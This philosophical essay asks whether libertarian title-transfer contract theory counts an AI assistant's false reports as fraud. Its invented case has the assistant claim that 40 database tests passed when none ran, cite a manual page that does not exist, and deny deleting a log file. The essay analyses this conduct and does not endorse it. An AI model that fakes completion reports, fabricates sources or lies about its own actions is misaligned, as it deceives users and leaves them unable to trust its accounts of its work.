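# When an AI Assistant Misreports Its Work: Implicit Contract, Title Transfer and Fraud

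## The question and the terms it uses

The title-transfer theory of contract is a libertarian account of why only some agreements deserve legal enforcement. Under this theory, a contract transfers ownership of a thing from one person to another, often on conditions, and a bare promise is not legally binding. Stephan Kinsella, a lawyer who has been revising the theory since the late 1990s, traces it in *The Title-Transfer Theory of Contract* (2024) to a 1977 article by Williamson Evers and a 1982 book by the economist Murray Rothbard. Kinsella and Rothbard both class fraud as a form of theft because, in their view, whoever gets money by deceit is holding money that still belongs to someone else.

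Rothbard and Kinsella's examples of fraud are rotten apples and cars that turn out to be older than the seller said. People now also pay for AI assistants and rely on their reports about tasks done, sources consulted and actions taken. Some of those reports are false. Whether a false report is fraud in Rothbard and Kinsella's sense is a narrower question than whether it is morally wrong, and a different one from whether existing consumer law forbids it.

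### An invented case

A freelancer who builds websites pays $20 a month for an AI assistant that can edit files and run programs on her server. She asks it to move the customer database of one of her clients, a small shop, to a new system and then run 40 tests, each comparing part of the new database with the old one. The assistant later reports that the move is complete and that all 40 tests passed, but it ran none of them. It also defends one of its settings by citing a page that does not exist in the database's manual. When the freelancer notices that a log file is missing from the server and asks about it, the assistant falsely denies having deleted it.

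The case is invented, but researchers have measured how often real assistants make false claims like these. The claim about the tests is a *false completion report*, a statement that the assistant has done a task or a check when it has not. The manual page is a *fabricated source*, a citation, quotation or document that the assistant presents as real but that does not exist or does not say what the assistant claims. The denial about the log file is a false account of the assistant's own actions. Some of these claims are much harder to catch than others. The freelancer can look up a manual page in a minute, but running 40 tests herself would take the time she was hoping to save, and the deletion may have left no trace except in records that the assistant could also edit.

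All three claims are clearly false, which keeps the case simple. Rothbard (1982), in *The Ethics of Liberty*, sorts statements that damage a person's reputation into true ones, ones the speaker knows to be false, and ones in a fuzzy zone where honest people will judge differently. If the assistant had said only that the move "went smoothly", its statement would have fallen in the fuzzy zone, unlike "All 40 tests passed".

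The freelancer is the *user*. The *model* is the trained program that generates the replies, and an *assistant* is a model that a company offers as a service for answering questions or carrying out tasks. The *provider* is the company that runs the model and receives the payment. A *deployer* is a business that builds its own product on a provider's model and sells or offers it to users. The freelancer's case has no deployer, because she pays the provider directly, and the provider holds her $20. If she had bought the same tool from a web-hosting firm that built it on the provider's model, her money would have gone to the hosting firm, which would have paid the provider under a separate agreement. The assistant holds no money in either case.

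### Ownership, consent and aggression

Kinsella's *What Libertarianism Is*, an essay for Mises Daily, defines ownership as the right to control a thing and possession as actual control of it. *Title* is another word for ownership in this sense. Someone who lends a neighbour a hammer still owns it while the neighbour has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on libertarianism, full ownership includes rights to use the thing and to keep others from using it, a right to compensation when someone uses it without permission, and rights of enforcement. Possession alone brings none of these. An owner can also lose possession without losing title. The farmer in Kinsella's *A Libertarian Theory of Contract* (2003) leaves his land for a week to buy supplies in a distant city and owns it the whole time.

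The distinction between holding and owning is less intuitive for money, because a person who holds a banknote usually owns it as well. The fraud argument requires that a company can hold $20 that still belongs to the customer who handed it over.

The neighbour with the hammer differs from a thief because the owner consented. Kinsella insists that an owner must communicate consent, since nobody can respect a boundary that the owner keeps secret. Owners can do this without words. In Kinsella's example, custom permits a neighbour who comes to borrow a cup of sugar to walk up the path and use the door knocker, and a no-trespassing sign would withdraw that permission. A diner who sits down in a restaurant agrees to pay for the meal without anyone mentioning payment. Consent can also have limits. A friend who borrows a car for the day has no permission to keep it for a month. The freelancer never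 told the provider that she was paying only for truthful reports, and few customers would think to, so any such limit on her consent must also come from custom and context.

The *non-aggression principle* is the rule that force is wrong except against someone who has used another's body or property without consent. In *Property and Exchange*, a chapter of *For a New Liberty*, Rothbard wrote that no one may aggress against the person or property of anyone else, and he defined aggression as the "initiation of the use or threat of physical violence" against either. Because only initiating violence counts as aggression, the principle allows self-defence and taking back stolen goods.

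Applying the principle requires knowing who owns what. Rothbard imagines an onlooker who sees one man seize a watch from another. The first man may be a robber, or he may be the owner recovering his watch from a thief, and the onlooker needs a theory of property to say which man is the aggressor. Kinsella similarly argues that taking an apple from someone's hand is aggression only if that person owns it.

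Fraud fits Rothbard's wording badly, since a swindler need not touch or threaten anyone. Rothbard includes it by calling it "implicit theft". Kinsella concedes that threats and fraud can look tacked on to a principle about physical attack, and he prefers to define aggression as any use of a person's body or property without that person's consent. That definition covers a quiet theft as well as a mugging. The freelancer's complaint depends on the broader definition, because nobody has threatened her.

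### A lie, a mistake, a broken promise and a fraud

A lie is a statement that the speaker knows to be false, and a mistake is a false statement that the speaker believes. If the freelancer forwards the assistant's report to the shop, she tells her client something false about the 40 tests, but she isn't lying, because she believes it. It is more contentious to say that an assistant believes something. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent of a lie is a *knowing falsehood*, a false statement made by a speaker who has, and in some sense uses, the information that it is false. An assistant that wrote "all 40 tests passed" when it had a record showing that no test had run might have told a knowing falsehood. One that wrote it after misreading a garbled test log would have made a mistake.

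Someone can break a promise without making a false statement about the facts. Kinsella describes a singer who asks a famous actor to come to her concert, hoping for publicity. The actor promises to be there but stays at home. He has let her down, but he has taken nothing that belonged to her, and Kinsella concludes that he has violated none of her rights. Similarly, in the freelancer's case, an assistant might say it will run the tests next and then stop, which is different from saying that the tests have run when they have not. A broken promise can also involve a false statement, since someone who promises with no intention of performing misstates his intentions.

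Rothbard and Kinsella disagree about debts. Rothbard treats a borrower who fails to pay $1,100 on the due date as having stolen $1,100 from the lender. Kinsella replies that a borrower who has no money has nothing of the lender's to hold back, and that being unable to repay "does not imply any misrepresentation". Kinsella's position is more useful here because it separates failure to deliver from deception. If every failure to deliver were theft, the freelancer would have the same complaint against an assistant that crashed halfway through the job and said so as against one that misreported its work.

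Fraud is the hardest of the four terms to define, because in ordinary speech it covers nearly any deception. Kinsella (2006), in *The Problem with “Fraud”*, complains that libertarians use the word just as loosely. He imagines falsely claiming on a website that he wrote *The Da Vinci Code*. People might well call him a fraud, but he asks who has been defrauded. He has similar doubts about a singles advertisement whose author says that he looks ten years younger than he is. Neither case has a victim who handed over property without genuine consent. In the title-transfer sense, fraud is holding another person's property while knowing that, because of one's own deception, the condition on which that person handed it over was not met. A seller who honestly believes that his bad apples are good has not met a condition of the sale and may owe the money back, but he has not committed fraud or theft.

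### Why the classification matters

Most people can condemn the assistant's report without deciding which of these it is. A libertarian who accepts the non-aggression principle cannot call for force against the provider on the basis of that condemnation alone, and he counts a court order to pay as force. Rothbard writes that it is no business of the law "to make people be truthful or to keep their promises". In his view, a man even has a right to print that his neighbour is a thief when he knows this is false, because the man owns his press and the neighbour does not own other people's opinions of him.

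Rothbard says that he is describing a right, not defending the conduct. *Why Libertarians Believe There is Only One Right*, an essay published by the Center for a Stateless Society (C4SS), an anarchist think tank, draws the distinction more starkly. Its author writes that he has a right to distribute Nazi propaganda, that it would be wrong of him to do so, and that he could still defend himself by force against anyone who tried to stop him. Many readers will find the libel example hard to accept, but the argument about assistants needs only the weaker claim that dishonesty by itself does not justify force.

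Harm alone does not justify force either. Rothbard's example is a boycott, whose organisers may deprive a shopkeeper of much of his income, and for petty reasons, without touching anything he owns. If the shopkeeper sends men to break up the picket, he becomes the aggressor. By the same reasoning, the freelancer might lose a weekend, the shop as a client and some of her reputation because of the assistant's report without gaining any right to use force. She could cancel her subscription, publish the exchange and warn other developers, but she could have a court take $20 from the provider only if that $20 was already hers. Under the principle, most lies are legally permissible, however shabby, so her claim depends on whether this one takes property.

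### The argument in steps

In Kinsella's standard example, Karen buys a bucket of apples from Ethan for $20, and Ethan represents the apples as fit to eat. She transfers title to the $20 on the condition that he is not knowingly selling her rotten ones. The apples are rotten and Ethan knows it, so he knows that the condition has failed and that the $20 is still Karen's. Kinsella concludes that Ethan is a thief. The argument below puts the freelancer in Karen's place.

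1. The user pays on the condition that the assistant performs truthfully, which includes giving a true account of the work it did, the sources it used and the actions it took.
2. The assistant's false claim defeats that condition, so title to the money, or to some part of it, does not pass.
3. The party that holds the money knows that the false claim has defeated the condition.
4. That party is therefore keeping, without the owner's consent, money that is not its own. Under the non-aggression principle this is theft, and the owner may use force to get the money back.

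The first two steps establish only that the money has not changed owner, while the third determines whether the provider stole it. If the first two hold and the third fails, the provider, like the honest seller of bad apples, may have to return the money but has not stolen it.

That step is easy in Ethan's case because he describes the apples, knows that they are rotten and keeps the $20 himself. In the freelancer's case, the assistant makes the false statement but the provider has the money, and perhaps nobody at the provider ever reads the exchange.

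## How title-transfer theory treats fraud as theft

### Why a promise alone does not bind

Mainstream lawyers and philosophers usually describe a contract as a promise that courts will enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* cites Charles Fried's *Contract as Promise* (1981), which puts promising at the centre of the subject. On that view, the freelancer could complain that the provider promised her honest help, or led her to expect it, and then didn't give it. Title-transfer theorists give that complaint no legal weight.

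In *Toward a Reformulation of the Law of Contracts* (1977), Evers asks why the law should enforce promises. Keeping them may be part of a good life, he writes, but so is being considerate to one's spouse, which is not a police matter. He also denies that anyone can own an expectation, because an expectation is only a state of mind. He gives the example of a woman who lets a suitor believe that she will accept him and then turns him down. Evers argues that the suitor has no claim against her, even if he spent money because of that belief.

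In *Property Rights and the Theory of Contracts*, a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard argues that if promises were binding in themselves, a court should be able to force a reluctant fiancé to marry. He admits that nobody proposes this and that courts used to award the jilted party money instead, but he thinks those awards also mistakenly treat a promise as binding.

Kinsella draws a different lesson from court practice. Courts seldom force anyone to sing, paint or build. Instead, they order the person who backed out to hand over money, or occasionally something unique such as a plot of land, so a successful contract suit ends in a transfer of property. This is good evidence that commerce can work without forced performance, but weaker evidence against the view that contracts are binding promises, since a court may order the payment because the defendant broke a promise.

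Kinsella also argues against protecting people who rely on a promise. Courts protect only reasonable reliance, but whether it is reasonable to rely on a bare promise depends on whether courts enforce bare promises, so reliance cannot explain why they enforce them. The reasoning is not entirely circular, because people also rely on promises from those whose reputation they trust. He starts from the view that people rely on the statements of others at their own risk.

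That rule is hard on the freelancer, who relied on the assistant's report when she told her client that the database was sound. Evers illustrates the rule with an uncle who promises to pay a student's way through Harvard but stops after three years because business is poor. The student has planned his life around the money and has not looked for a summer job, but he gets nothing for the fourth year because the uncle never gave up title to that money. In Evers's second version, the uncle agrees to pay if the student comes to dinner every week and talks about what he has learned. A student who does this is legally entitled to the money.

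### How ownership passes

Kinsella explains the power to sell by combining lending with abandonment. Anyone may claim an abandoned thing by taking possession of it, so if an owner abandons a hammer he has lent to a neighbour, the neighbour, who already has it, becomes its owner. Kinsella compares this to a man in a tree with a loaf of bread, who can drop it for any passer-by or toss it to a friend. A sale resembles the toss, since the seller gives the thing up in favour of one chosen person.

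Other people must be able to tell that the owner has consented. Evers therefore looks for observable conduct, which can involve a machine. If a man stocks a vending machine with cereal and dies, a customer who buys a box before the heir empties the machine gets good title, because the machine operates on terms the man set. Rothbard similarly faults Immanuel Kant for making a contract depend on agreement between two minds, which no court can inspect. By this standard, the freelancer's automatic card payment can transfer money, but a condition that existed only in her head cannot limit the transfer.

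Rothbard thought that whether an agreement transfers title depends on its wording. "I promise to give you $10,000 in one year" transfers nothing, whereas "I hereby agree to transfer $10,000 to you in one year's time" transfers title when the year is up. Kinsella thinks Rothbard and Evers fixated on the word "promise", which a speaker can also use to give something away. He seems right, because if ownership passes by communicated consent, no particular form of words can be essential. Hardly anyone who subscribes to an AI assistant explicitly states that they are transferring title.

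Randy Barnett, a law professor who thinks contracts bind people because they have shown an intention to be legally bound, has a more basic objection. In a 2024 email that Kinsella prints, he writes that the phrase "title transfer" begs the question, because it does not identify which commitments to transfer something are enforceable. Kinsella disagrees but does not argue the point there. The objection matters for the freelancer because she could know that contracts transfer title and still not know whether her $20 depended on truthful reports. To find out, she would have to look at what she and the provider communicated to each other, and Barnett would probably look there too.

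### Transfers with conditions

People often attach conditions when they give something up. Kinsella imagines telling his niece before dinner that a toy will be hers afterwards if she behaves. She becomes its owner only if she behaves and the toy still exists, though he leaves the second condition unstated. When two people swap a dollar for a chocolate bar, each gives up his own item on condition that the other does the same.

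The toy example shows that a transfer can depend on an unstated condition, but not that truthfulness is one. The condition that the toy exists follows from logic, because nobody can give away a toy that isn't there. A condition of honest reporting has to come from what people in that kind of dealing understand each other to mean.

A condition can also take effect after the money has changed hands. In another of Kinsella's examples, a lender advances $1,000 for remodelling a restaurant, and the contract provides that title returns to the lender as soon as the borrower tries to spend the money on anything else. The money therefore belongs to the borrower until he tries to buy lottery tickets with it, and if he completes the purchase, he steals it from the lender. If the lender had not secured that term in advance, the borrower would be gambling away his own money.

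### The bucket of apples

Under title-transfer theory, Karen can hand Ethan $20 for rotten apples and still own the money. Ethan's description of the apples as fit to eat determines what she is agreeing to buy, and she pays on the condition that he is not knowingly selling her rotten ones. In 2003, Kinsella stated only that Karen sets this condition, in a passage he quotes in his 2006 post on fraud. His 2023 revision adds that good faith is a default background condition of such transfers, so she need not state it.

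Ethan knows that the apples are rotten, so the condition fails and he gets possession of the $20 without title. Kinsella calls him a thief because Ethan also knows that he lacks title.

Ethan's lie is not theft by itself. If Karen had looked into the bucket and walked away, he would still have lied, but he would not have stolen anything.

Kinsella compares the case to the common-law crime of larceny by trick, in which a thief lies to get possession of someone's property but does not get title to it. A typical example is a man who borrows a car for the afternoon, intending all along to sell it. The owner agreed only to lend the car, so he can hand it over willingly and still be a victim of theft. But the common law had a separate offence, obtaining property by false pretences, for a swindler who persuades the owner to pass title as well. A fraudulent sale looks more like that offence, because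 Karen meant Ethan to keep the $20. Her case matches the car owner's only if the condition stopped title from passing, and the comparison cannot prove that it did. Kinsella is responding to James Child and Benjamin Ferguson, who deny that libertarian principles support a ban on fraud at all.

Kinsella also states Karen's condition in two ways. In his main statement, Ethan must not *knowingly* sell her rotten apples. A little later in the same chapter, the apples must be genuine. The results differ if Ethan sells her rotten apples that he honestly believes are good. Under the first version, he has met the condition, so he owns the $20 and Karen has no claim to it. If her condition was that the apples be good, it has failed, and the $20 is still hers although Ethan has done nothing dishonest.

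Kinsella's later restatement, in which A trades apples for B's bananas, mostly supports wording the condition in terms of quality. B gives up title to the bananas only if the apples are real and fresh, and Kinsella says A steals the bananas by knowingly giving rotten apples in exchange. The quality wording is easier to defend because it lets us ask who owns the money before asking whether anyone is to blame. It also avoids a slight circularity in the apples passage, where Kinsella explains fraud as the failure of a condition he labels "no fraud". For the freelancer, the condition would be that the assistant's reports are true, regardless of what the provider knows about them.

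### Rothbard's "implicit theft"

Rothbard treats fraud as theft without considering what the seller knows. In his example, a seller hands over a package that he says contains a radio, but it contains scrap metal. Rothbard concludes that the seller has stolen the buyer's money, because he took it without delivering what they agreed on. He says the same of a package that falls short of the five ounces the seller claimed. Evers likewise writes that a sale is fraudulent if the product is not as the warranty describes it. Read literally, these accounts make a shopkeeper guilty of fraud if he resells a sealed box in good faith and its contents are not as described.

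The reason lies in the phrase "implicit theft", which both writers apply to fraud. Rothbard had already argued in *Man, Economy, and State* (1962) that the law should enforce contracts because breaking one involves such theft. He means that one party keeps property that belongs to the other under their agreement, even without seizing it. In the later chapter, he applies the idea to the radio seller, an actor who keeps an advance without turning up and a borrower who cannot repay, though none of them need have lied.

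Kinsella rejects the idea, mainly because of what it implies for loans. Rothbard treats default as theft because the lender gave up the original $1,000 only on condition of getting $1,100 a year later. Kinsella replies that people borrow money to spend it, and a borrower can pay his suppliers only with money that is fully his, so his ownership can't depend on whether he repays the loan a year later. Kinsella also argues that an insolvent borrower can't transfer $1,100 he does not have, and compares this to giving away a miniature unicorn that one claims to have in one's pocket.

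Evers accepted that a borrower has full title to the loan until the due date, yet he still described a borrower who then fails to pay as defrauding the creditor, even if the borrower has no funds. Kinsella asks what property such a debtor is supposed to be detaining, and where the fraud is.

Kinsella also objects that if default were theft, a court could in principle punish a bankrupt as a thief. Rothbard thought imprisoning debtors was excessive, but Kinsella finds that answer makeshift, since Rothbard had conceded that default was theft. Kinsella adds that the economist Walter Block has used the idea of implicit theft to defend voluntary slavery contracts, which Rothbard opposed.

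This criticism does not apply to fraud because Ethan, unlike the bankrupt, has an actual $20 that never stopped being Karen's. Kinsella can therefore call Ethan's fraud theft in the ordinary sense. He counts fewer things as theft than Rothbard does, and his test depends on knowledge.

Kinsella's objection to Rothbard creates a problem for payments in advance, though. If the freelancer pays on the first of the month and title depends on every report the assistant will make until the thirty-first, the provider cannot tell on the second whether it owns the money. Kinsella rejects that uncertainty for a loan, and it is hard to see why he should accept it for a subscription. The restaurant loan suggests that title could instead pass at once and return to the customer if a report turned out to be false. But the customer and the provider would have to agree to such an arrangement beforehand, and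 in an earlier draft of Kinsella's chapter, the lender gets back only the funds that the borrower still holds. Karen's case does not raise this difficulty because Ethan's apples were already rotten when she paid.

### Paying for work

In another of Kinsella's examples, Karen agrees to pay Ethan $3,000 on a certain day if he has painted her house by then. Kinsella thinks only the money changes owner, and only if the work has been done. He considers it a mistake to call this a trade of money for labour, because the painter transfers no title to anything. On this analysis, when a customer buys help from an assistant, her money is the only property that the contract transfers.

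She therefore cannot compel the work. Evers argues that a landowner cannot force a builder to put up a building, because that would amount to forced labour. But if the builder has taken money in advance, he must return it, since title to it was conditional on his doing the job. Rothbard treats the actor's advance the same way. Kinsella, however, holds that someone who takes an advance and does not do the work is a thief only if he still has the money and refuses to return it.

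She also cannot recover the losses the failure caused her, unless she arranged for that beforehand. In Rothbard's example, theatre owners advertise an actor who never comes. If they had paid him nothing, they must bear their own losses. They could have asked him for a performance bond, an agreement that a fixed sum of his money becomes theirs if he stays away. They might have set the bond at twice their expected loss, as was customary in medieval and early modern Europe, so an expected loss of $10,000 would have meant a bond of $20,000. The freelancer asked for no bond, so under this theory she can claim at most the money she paid.

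Even that claim requires more than a disappointed expectation. In a 1978 article that Kinsella quotes, Evers wrote that neither mere promises nor "induced expectations" should be legally binding. If a provider advertised its assistant as reliable and the freelancer reasonably expected true reports, on Evers's view she would still have no claim unless truthfulness was a condition on which she paid.

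Rothbard and Evers accept that a transfer of money can be conditional on someone's reports. In Rothbard's version of the Harvard story, a grandfather pays his grandson's tuition on condition that the young man sends him weekly progress reports. Neither writer considers a grandson who invents his progress. But if a box of scrap metal does not count as a radio, an invented report should not count as a progress report, and the grandfather would have a good argument that the tuition money was still his.

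### Fraud, an unmet condition and poor work

A customer can be let down without being defrauded, and sometimes without having any claim to the money she paid. To separate these cases, suppose Karen is travelling and her painter, Ethan, collects the $3,000 after telling her that he has painted the whole house.

If he knows he left the back wall unpainted, he has committed *fraud*. Karen agreed to pay for a painted house, and he got the money through a false statement without meeting that condition.

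Suppose instead that Ethan worked into the evening, missed the back wall in the dark and honestly believes that he finished. What he tells Karen is still false and the house is still unfinished, so this is an *unmet condition*. The money has not become his and he should return it, but he is not a thief while he remains mistaken. Kinsella holds that a debtor who can pay on the due date and refuses is a thief, because he is then keeping money that belongs to the creditor. If Karen sent Ethan a photograph of the bare wall and he still refused to return the money, the same reasoning would make him a thief from that moment, though his original statement would still have been a mistake.

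He might also have painted every wall badly. If he and Karen agreed only that he would paint the house by a certain day, he has done so and the $3,000 is his, even if the paint is streaked. Karen can complain to her neighbours and hire someone else next time. If they agreed on a smooth finish, the streaks may mean that he failed to meet a condition of the payment. Whether the money is his depends on the conditions they agreed on, as well as on how bad the work is.

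Ethan and his customer may also have neglected to say what happens if he does most of the job. Evers discusses an offer of $100 to anyone who walks across the Brooklyn Bridge. He thinks the person who made the offer may withdraw it when the walker is halfway over, leaving the walker with nothing, however unfair that seems. Someone who wants to be paid by distance can ask for that at the start. On the same strict reading, Ethan would get nothing for painting three of four walls. Most customers would probably expect him to get something, and if both sides understood the deal that way, that understanding is part of the contract.

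### The report of 40 passed tests

The freelancer wanted the assistant to run the tests and tell her the results. If it had stopped early and said "I have not run the tests," it would have failed to do the work, but she could still have run them herself or warned her client. Instead, it ran none and reported 40 passes. Any condition she attached to the work or to the truth of the report has therefore failed.

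If the assistant had run 40 badly chosen tests that missed a serious error, its work would have been poor, but its report that "all 40 tests passed" would have been true. She would then have no claim unless she had paid for checks of a certain quality. The report she received describes a check that never took place, and in that respect it is closer to the radio box.

If she paid for tests and a true report of them, she did not get what the two sides agreed on. For Rothbard and Evers, that is nearly enough to make it theft, and neither asks what the seller knew. For Kinsella, if her payment depended on a true report, some or all of the money may still be hers, but the provider has stolen it only if it knows that it is keeping money to which the false report gave it no title.

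## Whether libertarian principles can condemn fraud at all

In his account of the apples, Kinsella assumes that a lie can prevent ownership from passing. Nearly all libertarians want the law to forbid fraud, and Child (1994), in *Can Libertarianism Sustain a Fraud Standard?*, reported that he had yet to find one who would tolerate it. He argued, however, that their own principles require them to permit it. If he is right, a libertarian court could not punish a fraudulent seller, award damages against him or undo the sale. The freelancer would then have no claim to her $20, even if the provider had known all along that the assistant invented the test results.

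### Two rights and a duty to look after oneself

Since no libertarian had produced a complete system from first principles, Child reconstructs one from what libertarians agree on. People own themselves and any property they have legitimately acquired, and each of these rights obliges everyone else not to interfere. Child follows Rothbard in limiting interference to force and threats of force. Without some limit, wearing a red shirt could count as interfering with the life of a neighbour who hates red, and people would be free to do very little. People may defend both rights by force, and the state has only the powers they delegate to it for that purpose. Child says the list is complete, so a libertarian who needs a right not to be lied to cannot simply add one.

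His other premise comes from the libertarian view that nobody has an enforceable duty to rescue others, however desperate they are. Child reasons that if I have no claim on your help, I am responsible for myself. He calls this the principle of self-responsibility and admits that libertarians seldom state it. In a market, it requires adults of normal ability to judge whether what they hear is likely to be true, know what they want, and weigh their options, including "the risk and cost of acting on false information". A buyer who had the chance to do this and did it badly cannot ask the law to reverse the result.

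### Jack's cow

Child then compares the ways in which property can change hands. In an ordinary sale, one person makes an offer and the other can think before accepting it. A robber who holds his victim down makes no offer and leaves the victim nothing to decide, so in Child's terms he circumvents the victim's judgement. A threat leaves the victim a decision, but it violates his right to personal security.

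Theft by stealth is a harder case for Child. Someone who hot-wires a car at night neither touches nor threatens its owner, yet every libertarian calls this theft. Child can't just add stealth to the list of forbidden methods, because a libertarian could then add fraud in the same way. He needs a reason for forbidding stealth that doesn't also cover fraud. His reason is that the sleeping owner received no offer and didn't know anything was happening, so the thief bypassed the owner's judgement as completely as a robber would.

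Child's example of fraud is the nursery story in which Jack swaps his cow for "magic" beans. Child supposes that Jack is an adult with normal abilities. Two con men offer Jack a trade, and he understands that it is a trade, thinks about what they tell him and accepts. They lie to influence him, but an honest seller who points out a product's best feature also tries to influence the buyer. Both appeal to the buyer's judgement instead of bypassing it. Nobody threatened Jack or took the cow without his knowledge, and he could have doubted what the men told him. Child concludes that the con men violated none of Jack's rights and may keep the cow.

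The freelancer is in much the same position. She knew what she was paying for, read the assistant's report, and was free to doubt it.

Jack's failure to check supports this argument less than it seems to. Arthur Krolman, a reader of the blog Natural Rights Libertarian who thinks libertarians should legalise fraud, argued there that the trickster and the dupe are both at fault. Mark Friedman, who runs the blog and has written a book defending the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, replied that if he forgets to lock his front door and a thief walks in, the thief is still entirely to blame. Child could answer that Friedman never agreed to let the thief take anything, whereas Jack handed over the cow. That distinction is fair, but it rests on Jack's agreement and not on his carelessness, so we need to know what he agreed to.

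A duty to check also undermines the reason people hire help. One reader of the economics blog Econlib (2009) suggested a compromise: a lie is fraud only if the victim could not reasonably have found out the truth. By that test, the freelancer should have looked up the manual page, but she needn't have rerun the 40 tests. Child's argument does not depend on checking being easy. He could say that she should have weighed the chance of a false report before subscribing, and paid less or done the work herself. His position is consistent, but it leaves the honest party to bear all the losses from the other's lies.

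### Three standards for sellers

Child describes three rules that a legal system might impose on sellers. Under *hard-boiled caveat emptor* ("let the buyer beware"), a seller may lie to people and trick them, as long as he does not use force, threats or theft by stealth. The *weak fraud standard* forbids him to misrepresent material facts explicitly. The *strong fraud standard* also forbids him to imply a material falsehood, or to leave out a material fact with intent to deceive. Ferguson (2018), in *Can Libertarians Get Away with Fraud?*, explains that a fact is material if the buyer would not have agreed, or not on the same terms, if she had known the truth.

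An assistant breaches the weak standard if it reports "All 40 tests passed" when no test ran, cites a manual page that does not exist, or denies a deletion that took place, provided that the truth would have made a difference to what the freelancer agreed to. If it had instead written, "The database is on the new system and the 40 tests are set up," every word might be true, and she would still think that the tests had run. Only the strong standard forbids that. It is also the only one that covers an assistant that never mentions that the tests failed to start, and then only if the omission was meant to deceive. Child's weak standard, as he words it, does not require intent to deceive. A complaint about silence is therefore harder to establish than one about a false report.

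Child thinks that even if libertarians could somehow justify the weak standard, they still couldn't justify the strong one. A duty to volunteer facts would give the buyer a claim on the seller's efforts that the seller never agreed to. This argument is persuasive for a stranger selling a used car, but less so for someone hired to do a job and report back, since he has agreed to provide that kind of information.

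Child thinks it would be arbitrary for libertarians to add a ban on fraud to their two basic rights, and that doing so would leave them no principled way to exclude other rules. He describes a car salesman who lies when a customer asks whether he prefers the red car to the green one across the street. The salesman lies again when the customer lists his income and debts and asks whether he can afford the red car, or asks for the lowest price. No libertarian wants a court to supervise these conversations, but Child sees nothing in libertarian principles that separates them from fraud. He also asks why a ban on fraud would not lead to bans on innocent mistakes, exorbitant prices and bargains made under economic pressure. Ferguson correctly replies that none of those involves deceit, but this does not answer the salesman example, which does involve deceit.

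### Warranties and the doubt about contracts

Child admits that a reply based on warranties "may be fatal" to his thesis. A seller who certifies that his claims are true gives the buyer a warranty, which is a contract. If a libertarian state may enforce contracts, buyers can insist on warranties, and soon nobody will deal with sellers who refuse to give them. The law would then enforce truthfulness without any general ban on fraud. Even Krolman, who opposes such a ban, thinks that contracts should serve the same purpose.

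Child responds by doubting whether libertarians can enforce contracts at all, since breaking a contract violates neither of the two basic rights. And if Jack should have anticipated false information, by the same reasoning people should anticipate insincere promises. Child leaves the full argument for another paper. In a footnote he adds that two libertarian theories of contract already assume that deceit is wrong. Eric Mack's presupposes a right not to be deceived, and Randy Barnett's relies on consent, which in Child's reading means informed consent. Using either theory to justify a ban on fraud would therefore be circular.

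The doubt is serious for people who think that contracts are binding promises. It does not apply to Kinsella (2024), who writes in *Libertarian Answer Man* that his system has no such thing as breach of contract. A court that takes the cow back from the con men is enforcing its owner's right to it, which is on Child's own list, rather than a promise.

Child also counts the power to dispose of a thing among an owner's rights, and someone who may give away a cow outright can presumably give it away on a condition. If Jack had said, "The cow is yours if these beans are magic," the con men would have taken a cow that still belonged to him. The con men could not appeal to self-responsibility, because Child uses that principle to stop people from undoing a *legitimate* transfer, and Jack would be denying that there had been a transfer. Jack states no such condition in the story, so the remaining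 dispute is whether a condition can be present when nobody states it.

### Deceit, intention and buying the truth

Ferguson agrees with Child that libertarian rights do not rule out fraud, but his argument is more general. In his example, A knows that a car is a lemon but assures B that it is fine and sells it to her for $1,000. Most people think that A has no right to the money. Ferguson traces this view to three beliefs: that deceit is wrong, that consent based on wrongful deceit is invalid, and that nobody justly holds what he acquired without valid consent. Libertarians can accept the third, but he argues that they cannot derive the first from their own principles. The problem extends beyond sales, since people also agree to sex, medical trials and jobs because of lies.

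Ferguson borrows a distinction from the political philosopher Hillel Steiner, who takes it from Kant. An act's virtue depends on the intention behind it, but its justice depends only on whether it is compatible with other people's rights. Deceit depends partly on intention, because the same false sentence can be a lie from one speaker and an honest mistake from another. If the lie violated B's rights, the mistake should violate them too, but neither self-ownership nor property gives her a right never to hear anything false. Ferguson allows that intention can affect how we should respond to a violation. We treat murder more severely than manslaughter, though both violate the victim's rights.

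He also does not think libertarians can condemn fraud just because lies influence consent. The options people have also influence what they agree to. Someone willing to pay $10 for a thing may refuse once she learns that another shop sells it for $3. Libertarians do not usually think a lack of good options invalidates a sale, so they need some further reason to treat lies differently.

B might try to protect herself by buying a contractual right to accurate information along with the car. Ferguson calls this promising but thinks it cannot succeed. If information is a good like any other, A can lie about its quality just as he lied about the car's. B could add a second contract requiring A to be honest about the first, but he could lie about that one too. The same is true of every further contract, so none of them protects her.

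### Other grounds for a ban

Some libertarians value rights for their effects, and they can ban fraud because of the damage it does. Jan Narveson, who bases libertarian rights on a social contract, describes restraints on force and fraud as simply what the market is. Ferguson cites the economist George Akerlof's finding that where quality varies and nobody polices fraud, sellers of inferior goods tend to destroy the market. A market in assistants whose reports users cannot easily check has some of the same features. But Ferguson objects that a fraudulent one-off sale of a unique object may harm no market, yet its victim has as much to complain about as any other. If libertarians set the threshold of harm low enough to cover every such case, they would also have to ban many other things that do only slight social harm. The freelancer's $20 is one of these small cases and threatens no market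 on its own.

Ferguson looks outside libertarianism for his own solution. He proposes that consent is invalid when someone obtains it by an act that is wrong according to a complete moral theory, even if the act violates no libertarian right. Lying is wrong under any plausible complete theory, at least other things being equal, so B's consent is invalid and A holds B's money unjustly. The proposal creates no general duty to tell the truth, because it applies only where a lie affects someone's consent.

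Libertarians who adopt this solution must give up the claim that every exchange that respects people's rights is just, a consequence Ferguson mostly accepts. If morality requires us to help people in dire need, a hard bargain with one of them may turn out to be invalid too. Ferguson also considers a woman who hates surprises and whose friend lures her to a surprise party by inviting her to a quiet dinner. He concludes that she has a genuine moral complaint, but he does not claim that she may use force or that the state should prohibit such deceptions. The freelancer would therefore have shown that the provider holds her money unjustly, but she would need a further argument before a court could take it back.

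Friedman prefers to condemn fraud on a ground he finds in Nozick. On Natural Rights Libertarian, he rejects Ayn Rand's description of fraud as an indirect use of force, since the victim hands over the money himself. He also objects to calling it theft, because a thief need not gain anyone's trust or even meet his victim. He thinks fraud and theft are both wrong because the perpetrator uses another person merely as a means to his own ends. This explains why being lied to is insulting better than a theory of title does. But it also covers much more than fraud, since people use each other through lies in friendships and love affairs that few libertarians want to police. Friedman does not claim that Nozick had an airtight justification for punishing fraud.

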